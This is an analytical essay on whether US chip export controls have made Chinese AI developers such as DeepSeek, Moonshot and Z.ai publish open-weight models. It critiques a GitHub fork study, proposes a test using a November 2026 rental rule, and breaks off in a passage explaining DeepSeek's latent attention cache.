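Estimates of the capability lag vary with the models and tests that analysts choose. Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3, they measured the gap in tasks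 instead of months and found a wide gap on the most serious kind of software break-in. Tom's Hardware suggests the overall lag could now reach nine months, but does not explain how it arrived at that figure.

Z.ai and DeepSeek had released the models in the Epoch and CAISI estimates before the November rule took effect, so those estimates can serve only as a baseline. A simple example shows how much slower releases might add. Suppose that each new open model trails the leader by four months when it comes out, that releases are evenly spaced and that the leader improves steadily. The open model does not change after its release, so its lag grows by one month every month until the next one replaces it. With six months between releases, the lag rises from four months to ten and averages seven. With L for the lag at release and T for the months between releases:

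Average lag = L + T/2

| Case | Lag at release (L) | Months between releases (T) | Average lag | Lag just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases every six months | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Releases every twelve months | 4 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Releases every twelve months, with each model six months further behind | 10 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Two developers taking turns, each with a twelve-month cycle | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

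Doubling the interval adds three months to the average. During those months, fewer people can use a given capability than could have without the restriction, which is the opposite of unintended diffusion. But the loss is temporary, because people can download the model once it is released.

The third case in the table does not assume that a late model is as close to the frontier as one released on time. If a developer finishes its planned model six months late, without improving it, the model is ten months behind the frontier at release. A developer that has lost much of its compute could easily end up in this position.

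The last case shows that a delay at one company may matter less than it seems, because users can choose the best open model from any developer. The lag depends on how often somebody releases a better one. Updates also shorten it. Since K3, Moonshot has released K3.1 Pro, which Tom's Hardware ranks as the strongest open-weight model. American developers publish open models too. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines Lab, scores the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. If Chinese developers slow down, releases like this could limit the effect on users, at least among small models.

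### Idle data centres and domestic chips

Even if the November rule slows Chinese developers, the data centres that companies built to serve them will remain. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of excess computing capacity in Asia since the rules tightened. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing constraints can reduce a data centre's customer revenue and the value of its collateral. An operator that has lost its Chinese tenants but still has loans to repay has good reason to offer its machines to others at a lower price. Local companies could use them to train their own models or run K3. The rule would then give more people access to compute while slowing the developers it was meant to restrict.

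The same rule limits how far this can go. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. The requirement also covers transfers within each country. An operator in Malaysia would need a licence to sell its machines to a Malaysian company, but not to sell them to a qualifying American company if it met the reporting conditions. Some of the surplus may therefore go to American companies that already have plenty of compute. There is evidence of idle capacity, but none yet that new users have taken it up.

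Delay might also speed up the development of Chinese chips. Chan told VOA he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but said the move to domestic hardware could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on this, and Chan thinks developers that have adapted to domestic chips will have a head start.

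Huawei's chips still lag far behind Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform about 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when serving a model, but it has only about five times the memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Since bandwidth matters more for serving than for training, Chinese chips may relieve the serving shortage first. Developers could then have enough machines to serve their existing models but too few to train new ones. They would have fewer new models to publish, and they could lose more business by publishing them because they could serve more customers themselves.

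## The case that developers open their models for other reasons

Chip controls can make developers more open only if a shortage of chips affects the decision to publish, and several developers give reasons unrelated to hardware. The fullest statement comes from Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and at first funded it entirely through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates his July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. When asked how DeepSeek could protect inventions it published, Liang answered that secrecy protects a lead only for a while, since OpenAI's closed models had not stopped others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's real protection was its staff's experience. He said the company lost nothing by publishing and that researchers gained the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial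 one". When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had moved from open models to closed ones, Liang said DeepSeek would not do the same.

In the same interview, Liang said that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been, but he did not connect the bans with publishing its models. DeepSeek had no consumer application at the time, and he said that cloud services were not its main goal. It was already publishing its models six months before the surge of users that overwhelmed it in January 2025, so having more customers than it could serve is unlikely to have been its original reason for publishing them.

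Founders may describe their motives generously, and "culture" is a more appealing explanation to recruits than a lack of machines. DeepSeek could also easily say it lost nothing by publishing when it had little business to lose. Its later conduct is better evidence of its motives. After it released R1 in January 2025, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. As ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out, those who run the weights on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing, so its income from business customers must come from selling hosted access. DeepSeek still kept publishing its models. In May 2026, while raising money, Liang told investors that open-source research would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026).

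Liang seems to think DeepSeek can give its models away and still make money. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he told investors that if technical progress stopped, selling hosted access could support a listed company. He has not confirmed the recording behind the transcript, though a source told the South China Morning Post that he addressed investors online.

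Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gives more commercial reasons. In March 2024 he called publishing a leading model irrational, but said that laggards might publish theirs "to stir things up", because a weak model has no value unpublished. By August 2025 Moonshot had published K2, and an interviewer asked whether the reason was belief or market manoeuvring. Yang said it was both, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. He thought publishing did little to improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up that wanted to train a legal assistant on top of K2.

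Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Qwen's openness came about partly by chance (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). The team had built a model with 1.8 billion parameters for its own experiments because it lacked the resources to run every test on one with 7 billion. In 2023 a junior colleague suggested publishing the small model so that students without much compute could finish their degrees. Phone makers then asked for a model between the two sizes. Scarce compute plays a part in Lin's story, but the shortage was mostly the students'. The story is also a better explanation of why Alibaba publishes small models than of why it would publish its largest.

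At the same conference Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, described how the company grew out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed its open-source projects. He said Chinese developers were publishing models "to make ourselves feel good" and that the gap with America might still be widening.

### Rival causes and what they predict

Kevin Xu argues in Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* that a trailing developer can use openness against the leader. Most Chinese laboratories admitted they were behind when ChatGPT appeared. By giving models away, a follower can attract outside improvements and make it harder for the leader to charge high prices. Xu thinks Meta, which faced no chip controls, published its Llama models in 2023 for the same reason. If he is right, we would expect developers to close their models once they take the lead. Moonshot's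 release of K3 is a hard case for this prediction, because the model beat leading American systems on some tests but trailed them on others.

A small company has little reason to undercut the leader for its own sake. If K3 forces OpenAI to lower its prices, every buyer of AI benefits, but Moonshot alone bears the cost of giving K3 away. Finding customers, the reason Yang gave, benefits Moonshot more directly.

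Kotasthane and his co-authors add that competition at home also pushes developers to open their models. By early 2026 companies had registered 820 language models with the Chinese regulator, and in this crowded market some start-ups that tried to charge for closed models had to give up. If this explanation is right, openness should decline as weaker companies fail. The authors argue that the controls could speed up those failures by pushing laboratories onto more expensive domestic hardware and exhausting the poorer ones' money. In that case a restriction that encourages openness at first might reduce it later.

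Young developers also have to prove that they have a model of their own. A company that offers only a chat service could be passing its users' questions to somebody else's model, whereas published weights can be downloaded and tested. This motive should be strongest in start-ups looking for investors and fade as they become established. DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern well, since it had published models for years before it took its first outside investment in 2026. That round raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to Sinocism (2026). DeepSeek may still have wanted to convince users and other researchers.

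Reputation and academic habit are harder to separate. Liang's team were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, who normally earn credit by publishing. Xu argues that Chinese laboratories adopted openness from the universities they work with. At Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, researchers who want promotion must spend time at companies the university invests in. If Xu is right, laboratories with close university ties should publish more, however many chips they have. Z.ai fits this prediction. But American laboratories also hire from universities, as Xu acknowledges, and most of the leading ones keep their models closed, so academic habit alone cannot explain openness.

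Companies that sell computing have a direct commercial reason to publish their models. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, says that open models create demand for the computing needed to train and run models, which Alibaba rents out. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and Kotasthane and his co-authors attribute a significant part of that growth to developers building on its Qwen models. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models in the hope of selling more chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

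This explains Alibaba and Nvidia well, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no large cloud business. Tsai himself says that companies which only develop models struggle to make money from openness. Owning a cloud business also doesn't always lead to openness. ByteDance has one, and Xu called the company a hold-out in June 2025.

Chinese state policy favoured open source well before the chip controls, and the first national AI strategy, published in 2017, made it one of its basic principles. But a national policy cannot explain why two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Moonshot, made different choices. Kotasthane and his co-authors find no evidence that the state contributed to DeepSeek's breakthrough, and they think the government became more enthusiastic about open models after seeing how well R1 was received abroad. The government's support is also conditional, since regulators have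 been consulting companies about limits on foreign downloads.

### The Takshashila Institution's case against scarcity

In a paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian public policy research centre, Kotasthane and his co-authors use these other causes to argue that scarce serving capacity is "at most, a secondary factor" in open releases. One of their two arguments is that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity. They say older chips such as Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B handle standard work well enough.

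They give no figure for the idle capacity. They also mention that Chinese cloud providers have been under pressure to raise their prices for AI computing. They attribute this to costs, but companies with many idle machines usually cut prices to fill them. Their only reference for the idle-capacity argument is a June 2025 RAND report by Kyle Chan and colleagues, which RAND's newsletter, *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025), sums up as finding "some waste" in Chinese industrial policy. Even if the report documents a large surplus, it came out before the shortages at Moonshot and Z.ai, so it is not evidence against those shortages. Luong's figures on underused data centres are better support for the argument, if those machines can run the largest models.

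Their other argument is that developers with plenty of compute publish their models too. Meta is a good example, since it published Llama while it owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips and faced no export controls.

Alibaba is a weaker example. Lin told the Beijing conference that meeting delivery requirements already used the vast majority of Qwen's compute. He thought American developers might have ten to a hundred times as much compute. Alibaba could therefore have the most chips in China and still lose little by publishing. But Lin was explaining why Qwen had so little compute left for research, and he did not say that Alibaba was turning customers away.

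### Chip supply and openness across developers

The table compares nine developers to see whether those short of chips are the ones that publish their best models. It counts American companies as not short of chips because they can order more when demand rises, even if they have to wait.

| Developer | Short of chips? | Best model open? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Yes; it blamed the price of V4 Pro on scarce high-end compute | Yes |
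| Moonshot, 2026 | Yes; it stopped taking new subscribers | Yes |
| Z.ai, 2025–26 | Yes; it capped sign-ups for its coding product | Yes |
| Alibaba, 2025–26 | Partly; deliveries used most of Qwen's compute | No; it kept Qwen3-Max closed but published many smaller models |
| ByteDance, 2025 | Probably; it was under the same controls | No |
| Meta, 2023–25 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia, 2026 | No; it designs the chips | Yes |
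| OpenAI, 2026 | No | No, though it has published smaller models |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | No |

A shortage of chips is neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to open its models. Meta and Nvidia published their best models without being short of chips, while ByteDance kept its best model closed under the same export controls as Moonshot. Moonshot itself was still keeping its models closed in March 2024, despite the controls. By the time it published K2, DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open model could attract. But the US government had also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, so a tighter chip supply might have contributed to the change.

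This evidence does not rule out the more modest claim that scarcity makes openness more likely. Nine well-known developers are too few to test that claim, and their decisions are not independent. For example, according to Tsai, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holiday travel after DeepSeek released R1 and stayed at the office until it had a competitive model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have good access to chips and have models at or near the frontier, so the table cannot separate the effect of having enough chips from the effect of being ahead, as Xu's argument would require.

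It is also hard to know which developers are short of compute. According to leaked minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, reported by ChinaTalk, Liang said Huawei had allocated the company 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. He reportedly added that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". In 2024 the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had over 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, while DeepSeek publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100s. If DeepSeek has far more compute than it admits, it is a much weaker example of a developer that publishes because it is short of compute.

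### How a restriction can strengthen an older motive

The controls may lead a developer to publish more even if it already had a reason to publish before them. In the earlier numerical example, a developer with enough machines for all its customers loses $40 by publishing, while one with half as many loses nothing. If publishing brings each of them $60 in cloud sales, both will publish, and the shortage makes no difference. If it brings only a better reputation worth $10, the developer with enough machines will keep its model closed and the one with too few will publish. In that case the controls change the decision, even though the motive for publishing has nothing to do with chips.

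The controls may also have prolonged Chinese developers' motive to undercut the leader with open models. These developers were already behind in late 2022, too soon for the new controls to have caused the gap, but the controls may since have kept them from catching up. The controls may also have given Beijing more reason to support open models that domestic companies can share. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, reports that the controls reinforced Beijing's existing belief that dependence on foreign AI was a security risk.

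Kotasthane and his co-authors call China's openness "overdetermined", meaning that it has enough causes to survive the loss of one. They also quote Luong, who describes the Chinese strategy as "not a second-best adaptation to semiconductor export controls, but a coherent doctrine", though elsewhere Luong leaves open whether it reflects preference or necessity. Openness may well be overdetermined for China as a whole, but individual developers have fewer reasons to publish. Alibaba can expect cloud sales from an open model, so it would probably keep publishing if the controls ended. Moonshot has no such income, so it might have kept K3 closed if it had had enough chips to serve everyone who wanted the model.

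## Whether chip controls made Chinese AI more open

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses records from GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, to check whether Chinese developers turned to open models just after the chip controls tightened. The test relies on timing because nobody can observe what Moonshot would have done without the controls. It appears to be the only published study that directly tests the link between the controls and openness.

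A GitHub repository is an online folder that holds a project and the history of its changes. The researchers counted each repository's weekly forks, which are copies made in other developers' accounts.

They then ran an event study, which compares the weeks just before an event with the weeks just after it, assuming that little else changes in so short a time. They chose four dates: 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act became law; 7 October 2022, when BIS issued its first broad chip controls; and 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024, when BIS tightened them. The study covers five weeks either side of each date and measures changes relative to the week before the event.

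Chinese forks might rise after one of these dates because language models were becoming popular everywhere, or because Chinese programmers were having a busy month. The study therefore makes two more comparisons. It subtracts the American change from the Chinese one, which removes trends common to both countries. It then subtracts the same gap for repositories that have nothing to do with language models, which removes whatever made Chinese programmers busier in general. The result is a triple difference:

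Triple difference = (China − US, language-model repositories) − (China − US, other repositories)

Suppose forks of language-model repositories rise by 10 in China and 4 in the United States, while forks of other repositories rise by 3 in China and 1 in the United States. China's increase is larger by 6 for language-model repositories and by 2 for other repositories, so the triple difference is 6 − 2 = 4.

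Across the four dates, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the group that the study associates with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per repository every eight weeks. The paper doesn't give the number of forks before each event, so it's unclear whether this is a large percentage increase. This difference also covers only language-model repositories. The paper reports the triple difference, which is the better test, only in a graph. Jin and colleagues add that the gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to chips.

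### Time zones, holidays and model launches

The study infers a developer's country from the time of day they made a fork. It counts forks made in hours 0 through 17 as Chinese, which is 18 of the 24 hours, and the rest as American. The paper does not give the time zone. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub uses for its public event records, the Chinese group includes forks made during the whole working day in Europe and India and during the morning on the US east coast.

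The unequal hours alone could produce much of the result. The two increases add up to 0.155 forks per repository per week. If a worldwide rise of that size were spread evenly across the day, the Chinese group would get three-quarters of it, about 0.116, and the American group about 0.039. The gap would be 0.078, roughly 60 per cent of the study's gap, even if Chinese and American developers had reacted identically. Forks aren't spread evenly across the day, so the real distortion could be larger or smaller. The triple difference doesn't remove this distortion, because a worldwide surge of interest in language models would leave forks of the other repositories unchanged. Comparing percentage changes would be fairer, since a worldwide surge should raise both groups' forks by similar percentages.

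Holidays are another problem. The study's baseline is the week before 7 October 2022, which was almost exactly China's National Day holiday, so Chinese forks would probably have risen the following week with or without chip controls. In 2024 the baseline week included Thanksgiving, which would exaggerate the later rise in American forks, but the weeks after it included Christmas, which would hide the rise. The comparison with other repositories corrects for this only if a holiday changes the number of forks by the same amount in both groups.

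AI companies also released new models during these windows. Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, and the study's list of language-model repositories is a list of generative AI projects, so it may include image generators. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four dates. Chinese developers had good reason to copy V3 and the tools for running it, regardless of what the US government had done that month. The study leaves out the most extreme one per cent of values, which may exclude V3's own repository but not the wider interest it caused. One advantage of the short windows is that they all exclude ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

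The CHIPS Act is also a doubtful choice for the first date, because it mainly subsidised American chip production, and Jin and colleagues list it among domestic investments. Its window overlaps with the next one for about eleven days in September 2022, so the study counts forks from those days as both after the first event and before the second.

None of the four rules could have caused a severe chip shortage within five weeks, because Chinese companies kept the chips they already had. If the rules caused the extra forks, developers must have been reacting to the news and to what they expected next.

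### Copying open models and deciding to publish them

Even a perfect count of Chinese forks would measure demand for open models, but the argument from scarcity is about supply, specifically companies like Moonshot deciding to publish their weights. For example, an engineer in Shenzhen who forks the code for Meta's Llama adds to the count without any Chinese company publishing a model.

If controls make Chinese customers prefer models they can run themselves, a developer gains more by publishing one. Jin and colleagues make a similar argument, that restrictions raise the value of systems people can run and adapt locally. But forks are poor evidence that developers want independence. A fork stays on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so it doesn't protect a Chinese developer against losing access to the site. Someone worried about that would download the code, which doesn't count as a fork.

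The study also has some evidence on supply. Chinese developers released many more open models after 2022, and Z.ai and Moonshot moved from mixed strategies to more open ones. But this is only a rise over time, which the launch of ChatGPT could explain as well as the controls could. The government's support for openness also predates its 2017 AI strategy. The 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, one of the policy documents the study examines, encouraged open and collaborative innovation.

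Jin and colleagues report that the controls are associated with greater openness, and that the extra forks are consistent with a shift towards open models. They don't claim to have proved that the controls caused the greater openness.

### Where Chinese models have spread

The study is more useful for showing who has taken up Chinese open models since their release. It finds that developers in China and the United States forked models such as DeepSeek's R1 at similar rates just after release. Growth then levelled off sooner in the United States, and the Chinese totals ended up much higher. These counts use the same 18-hour definition of China, so they probably overstate the Chinese share.

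Publishing the weights also let many other developers build on them. The study compares 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that outside developers made from them. Among models of similar size, the best outside versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests, and the advantage was greatest for small models. Part of this advantage is due to selection, because the best of 1,792 attempts will look good partly by luck. Some developers may also have tuned their versions to the tests.

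Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers for the names of five families of open models, and found that American and Chinese researchers engaged with the Chinese ones at broadly comparable rates. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the use of open and closed models instead, and finds a national difference. Among papers that used only one family of models, authors at Chinese institutions had 2.87 times the odds of using an open one that other authors had, or 2.13 times after adjusting for field of research. If half of the other authors' papers used open models, the adjusted figure would mean that about 68 per cent of the Chinese papers did.

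These findings are compatible, since American researchers who use open models may often choose Qwen while most of their colleagues use closed ones. Chip controls may not explain the gap in the second study. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so a researcher in Beijing has fewer closed models to choose from. The use of open models also rose among all the groups in that study, including authors with no link to China.

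Companies mention Chinese models in their research too. Jin and colleagues examined papers linked to 35 American and 11 Chinese companies and found that each group somewhat preferred models from its own country but mentioned both. By contrast, American patent applications and granted patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek.

The researchers think that legal review and political caution keep American companies from naming Chinese models in their patents, and that the companies use these models more than the patents suggest. This is plausible, but publication delays are a simpler explanation for some of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so one filed just after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 would not have appeared until July 2026. The delay can't explain everything, because Alibaba released the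 first Qwen models in 2023. The papers also don't show that American companies sell products based on Chinese models, because a company whose researchers mention Qwen in a paper may only have tested it.

### Studies of companies on the Entity List

Research on earlier US sanctions doesn't settle the question either. Two studies of Chinese companies on the US government's Entity List disagree about whether sanctions increased research spending. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones between 2015 and 2022 and found that sanctions did not increase research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) compared companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges before and after they were sanctioned, using data from 2017 to 2022 and accounting for the different dates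 of the sanctions. It found that both research spending and patent applications rose.

Neither study measures openness. More research doesn't necessarily mean more sharing, and a patent publicly describes an invention but gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. The data also end in 2022, before Chinese developers had released most of their language models.

### A test using the November 2026 rule

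The new rule on rented chips allows a better test, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. A researcher could track how often each developer publishes its models, then compare the change among heavily affected developers with the change among the rest. Anything that affected all of them equally, such as a general trend toward open models, would not affect the difference between the two groups.

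The researcher would first need to know how much compute the rule takes from each developer. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that machines rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, though it calls these figures illustrative. Judging roughly from Paul Triolo's remarks to VOA, Moonshot and Alibaba are more exposed than Z.ai and DeepSeek. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

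Rental bills alone would be misleading because recommender systems are exempt. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres for Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one short-video company, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. The company can keep the machines it rents if they only choose videos for users.

DeepSeek is also an imperfect example of an unaffected developer. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited its chatbot to free up machines for training, so it is short of compute even if the rule has little effect on it.

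The test should measure both the share and the number of major models that developers publish openly. The invented figures below show why.

| Developers | Major models in the year before | Published | Major models in the year after | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily affected | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Lightly affected | 10 | 6 (60%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |

The share of models published rose by 20 percentage points among the heavily affected developers and by 10 among the others, so the rule appears to have made developers more willing to publish. But the heavily affected developers released two fewer open models than before, while the others released one more.

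Models that developers had finished training before the rule would be especially informative. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of open releases, points out that chip controls may slow the training of later models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. The rule could affect only whether developers published these finished models, mainly by leaving them with fewer machines to serve users. If heavily affected developers published more of these models than other developers did, this would be good evidence for the argument from serving capacity.

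If a shortage of machines leads developers to publish their models' weights, they should run short, or expect to, before they commit to publishing. A researcher could record when each company limits sign-ups, raises prices and first promises to release the weights. Moonshot has already provided some of this evidence. In October 2026 it apologised for limiting usage after it released K3.1 Pro. Internal forecasts of demand would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

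The cleanest before-and-after comparison would leave out the months from early November to February 2027. After US officials expressed concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before the rule took effect. The licence deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027.

Other policies could affect the comparison. Chinese developers worry that Washington will restrict or ban their open models, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia, according to Business Standard. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese government is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. Either measure might affect Moonshot more than a developer with weaker models, and the comparison would then mix its effect with that of the chip rule.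 ChinaTalk also considers enforcement of the chip rule uncertain. It notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese developers might rent there. If they lost little compute, a finding of no change would not be evidence about the effects of scarcity.

The biggest difficulty is the small number of developers. Triolo's remarks are enough to classify only four, two in each group. Even if both heavily affected companies became more open than both of the others, that pattern would arise by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two developers out of four. With eight developers, four in each group, the chance would fall to one in 70. The researcher would therefore need to include smaller companies such as MiniMax and find out how much compute each one rents.

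Results will also take time. Moonshot will have released two major models under the full rule by about early 2028 if it keeps releasing one every six months, or by about 2029 if it slows to one a year.

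## Whether methods and chips developed under scarcity reach others

Chip controls could spread AI capability even without making any developer more willing to publish its models. A shortage might lead engineers to invent methods that use less compute, or Huawei to build chips to replace those Nvidia cannot sell in China, and people elsewhere might then use those methods or chips. This would be unintended diffusion only if the controls caused or hastened the invention, and if it reached people who would otherwise have lacked it.

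According to the theory of induced innovation, scarcity of an input prompts people to invent ways of using less of it. The idea goes back to *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in which John Hicks argued that higher wages encourage the invention of machines that replace workers. By the same reasoning, a chip shortage should encourage methods that reach the same performance with fewer chips.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, showed that scarcity can also discourage invention. An invention has a bigger market if the input it works with is plentiful. If a new method saves 20 per cent of compute, a developer that spends $1 billion on compute saves $200 million, while one that spends $10 million saves $2 million, so the first has far more reason to pay engineers to look for such a method. In a 2010 paper, Acemoglu concluded that labour scarcity encourages invention if the new technology makes an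 extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes an extra worker more valuable.

A compute-saving method may make extra chips less valuable if it lets a small model do the work of a large one, but more valuable if it gets more out of every chip, because its inventor could use the extra chips to train a bigger model. Chip controls are also harsher than a price rise, because a Chinese laboratory cannot legally buy a Blackwell chip at any price. It may therefore value a saved chip at much more than Nvidia would charge for one. Whether chip controls speed up invention or slow it down can't be settled by theory alone.

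Economists have asked the same question about regulations that raise costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde's well-known argument that good environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly or fully repay the cost of compliance. It also cites a 2017 review which found that such rules can encourage cleaner technologies and generally have small effects on competitiveness. So a rule can redirect invention, at least when it covers a whole industry and gives the inventor many customers, but chip controls fall mainly on the developers of one country.

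### Whether the controls caused the savings

Research on Chinese companies provides limited evidence on this question. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Management Science* by Han, Jiang and Mei for the finding that US restrictions appear to have spurred domestic substitution. Han, Jiang and Mei use patents to measure how far Chinese and American technology have separated. In their data, separation is associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value for companies. The data mainly cover the first two decades of this century, before the chip controls. The two studies of sanctioned companies described earlier disagree about whether sanctions raised research spending.

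Switching to another company's chips is also different from learning to use fewer chips. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's may need more of them, because each Huawei chip is weaker.

Jin and colleagues looked for savings more directly, by counting research papers. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms about using less compute or memory, such as compression, faster inference and running models on phones. For each quarter they subtracted the American count from the Chinese one, then subtracted the gap from the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. (Their caption gives the baseline as 2020, presumably by mistake, since the papers start in 2022.) The gap widened after the controls, and they conclude that China's relative emphasis on efficiency increased.

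The gap between two countries' raw counts of efficiency research can widen even if neither focuses more on efficiency. Suppose efficiency makes up 1,000 of China's 10,000 contributions to AI research and 800 of America's 8,000. If Chinese output doubles, American output grows by a quarter, and efficiency remains a tenth of each, the counts become 2,000 and 1,000, and the gap grows from 200 to 1,000. The study's graphs of total output show that Chinese AI research was growing quickly.

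Larger teams also inflate the count, because it counts authors rather than papers. It includes work on microcontrollers and other small devices, which would need compact models even if China could buy any chip Nvidia makes. A better test would compare the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency in data centres.

Large savings were also common before the controls, as Lin and Heim's figures show. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the American company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost.

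Developers with plenty of chips kept finding savings after 2022. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cheaper model in that comparison was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, and Google designs its own AI chips. A company that serves millions of users has a reason to make each answer cheaper, whether or not it can buy more hardware.

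Unrestricted developers publish less than restricted ones, so it is hard to tell which save more. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. An American laboratory could have found the same savings as DeepSeek without publishing them. DeepSeek's papers are therefore better evidence that it shares its methods than that scarcity made it more inventive.

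### How DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory

DeepSeek introduced one of its most influential methods, multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model in May 2024. The method reduces the memory a model needs for text it has already read or written.

A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier tokens. For each earlier token it computes a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the next one, and a value, which carries the information the model takes from it. It does this in parallel units called heads, in every layer of the model. To avoid recomputing all the keys and values for each new token, the machine stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the machine has to read through it to produce each new token, so the main limit becomes the speed of memory rather than of arithmetic.

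Other researchers had already found ways to shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023, several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's latent attention instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and stores only that. The model learns during training how to compress them. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain that sharing keys and values performs less well than giving each head its own set, while DeepSeek's method performs better than separate sets and uses a much smaller cache.

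*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, compares V3's cache with those of two models that use grouped-query attention. The table gives the paper's figures per token, and figures calculated from them for requests of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The last column is for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves roughly 450 for the cache.

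| Model whose cache size is used | Cache per token | Cache per request | Requests that fit in 450 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 64 |
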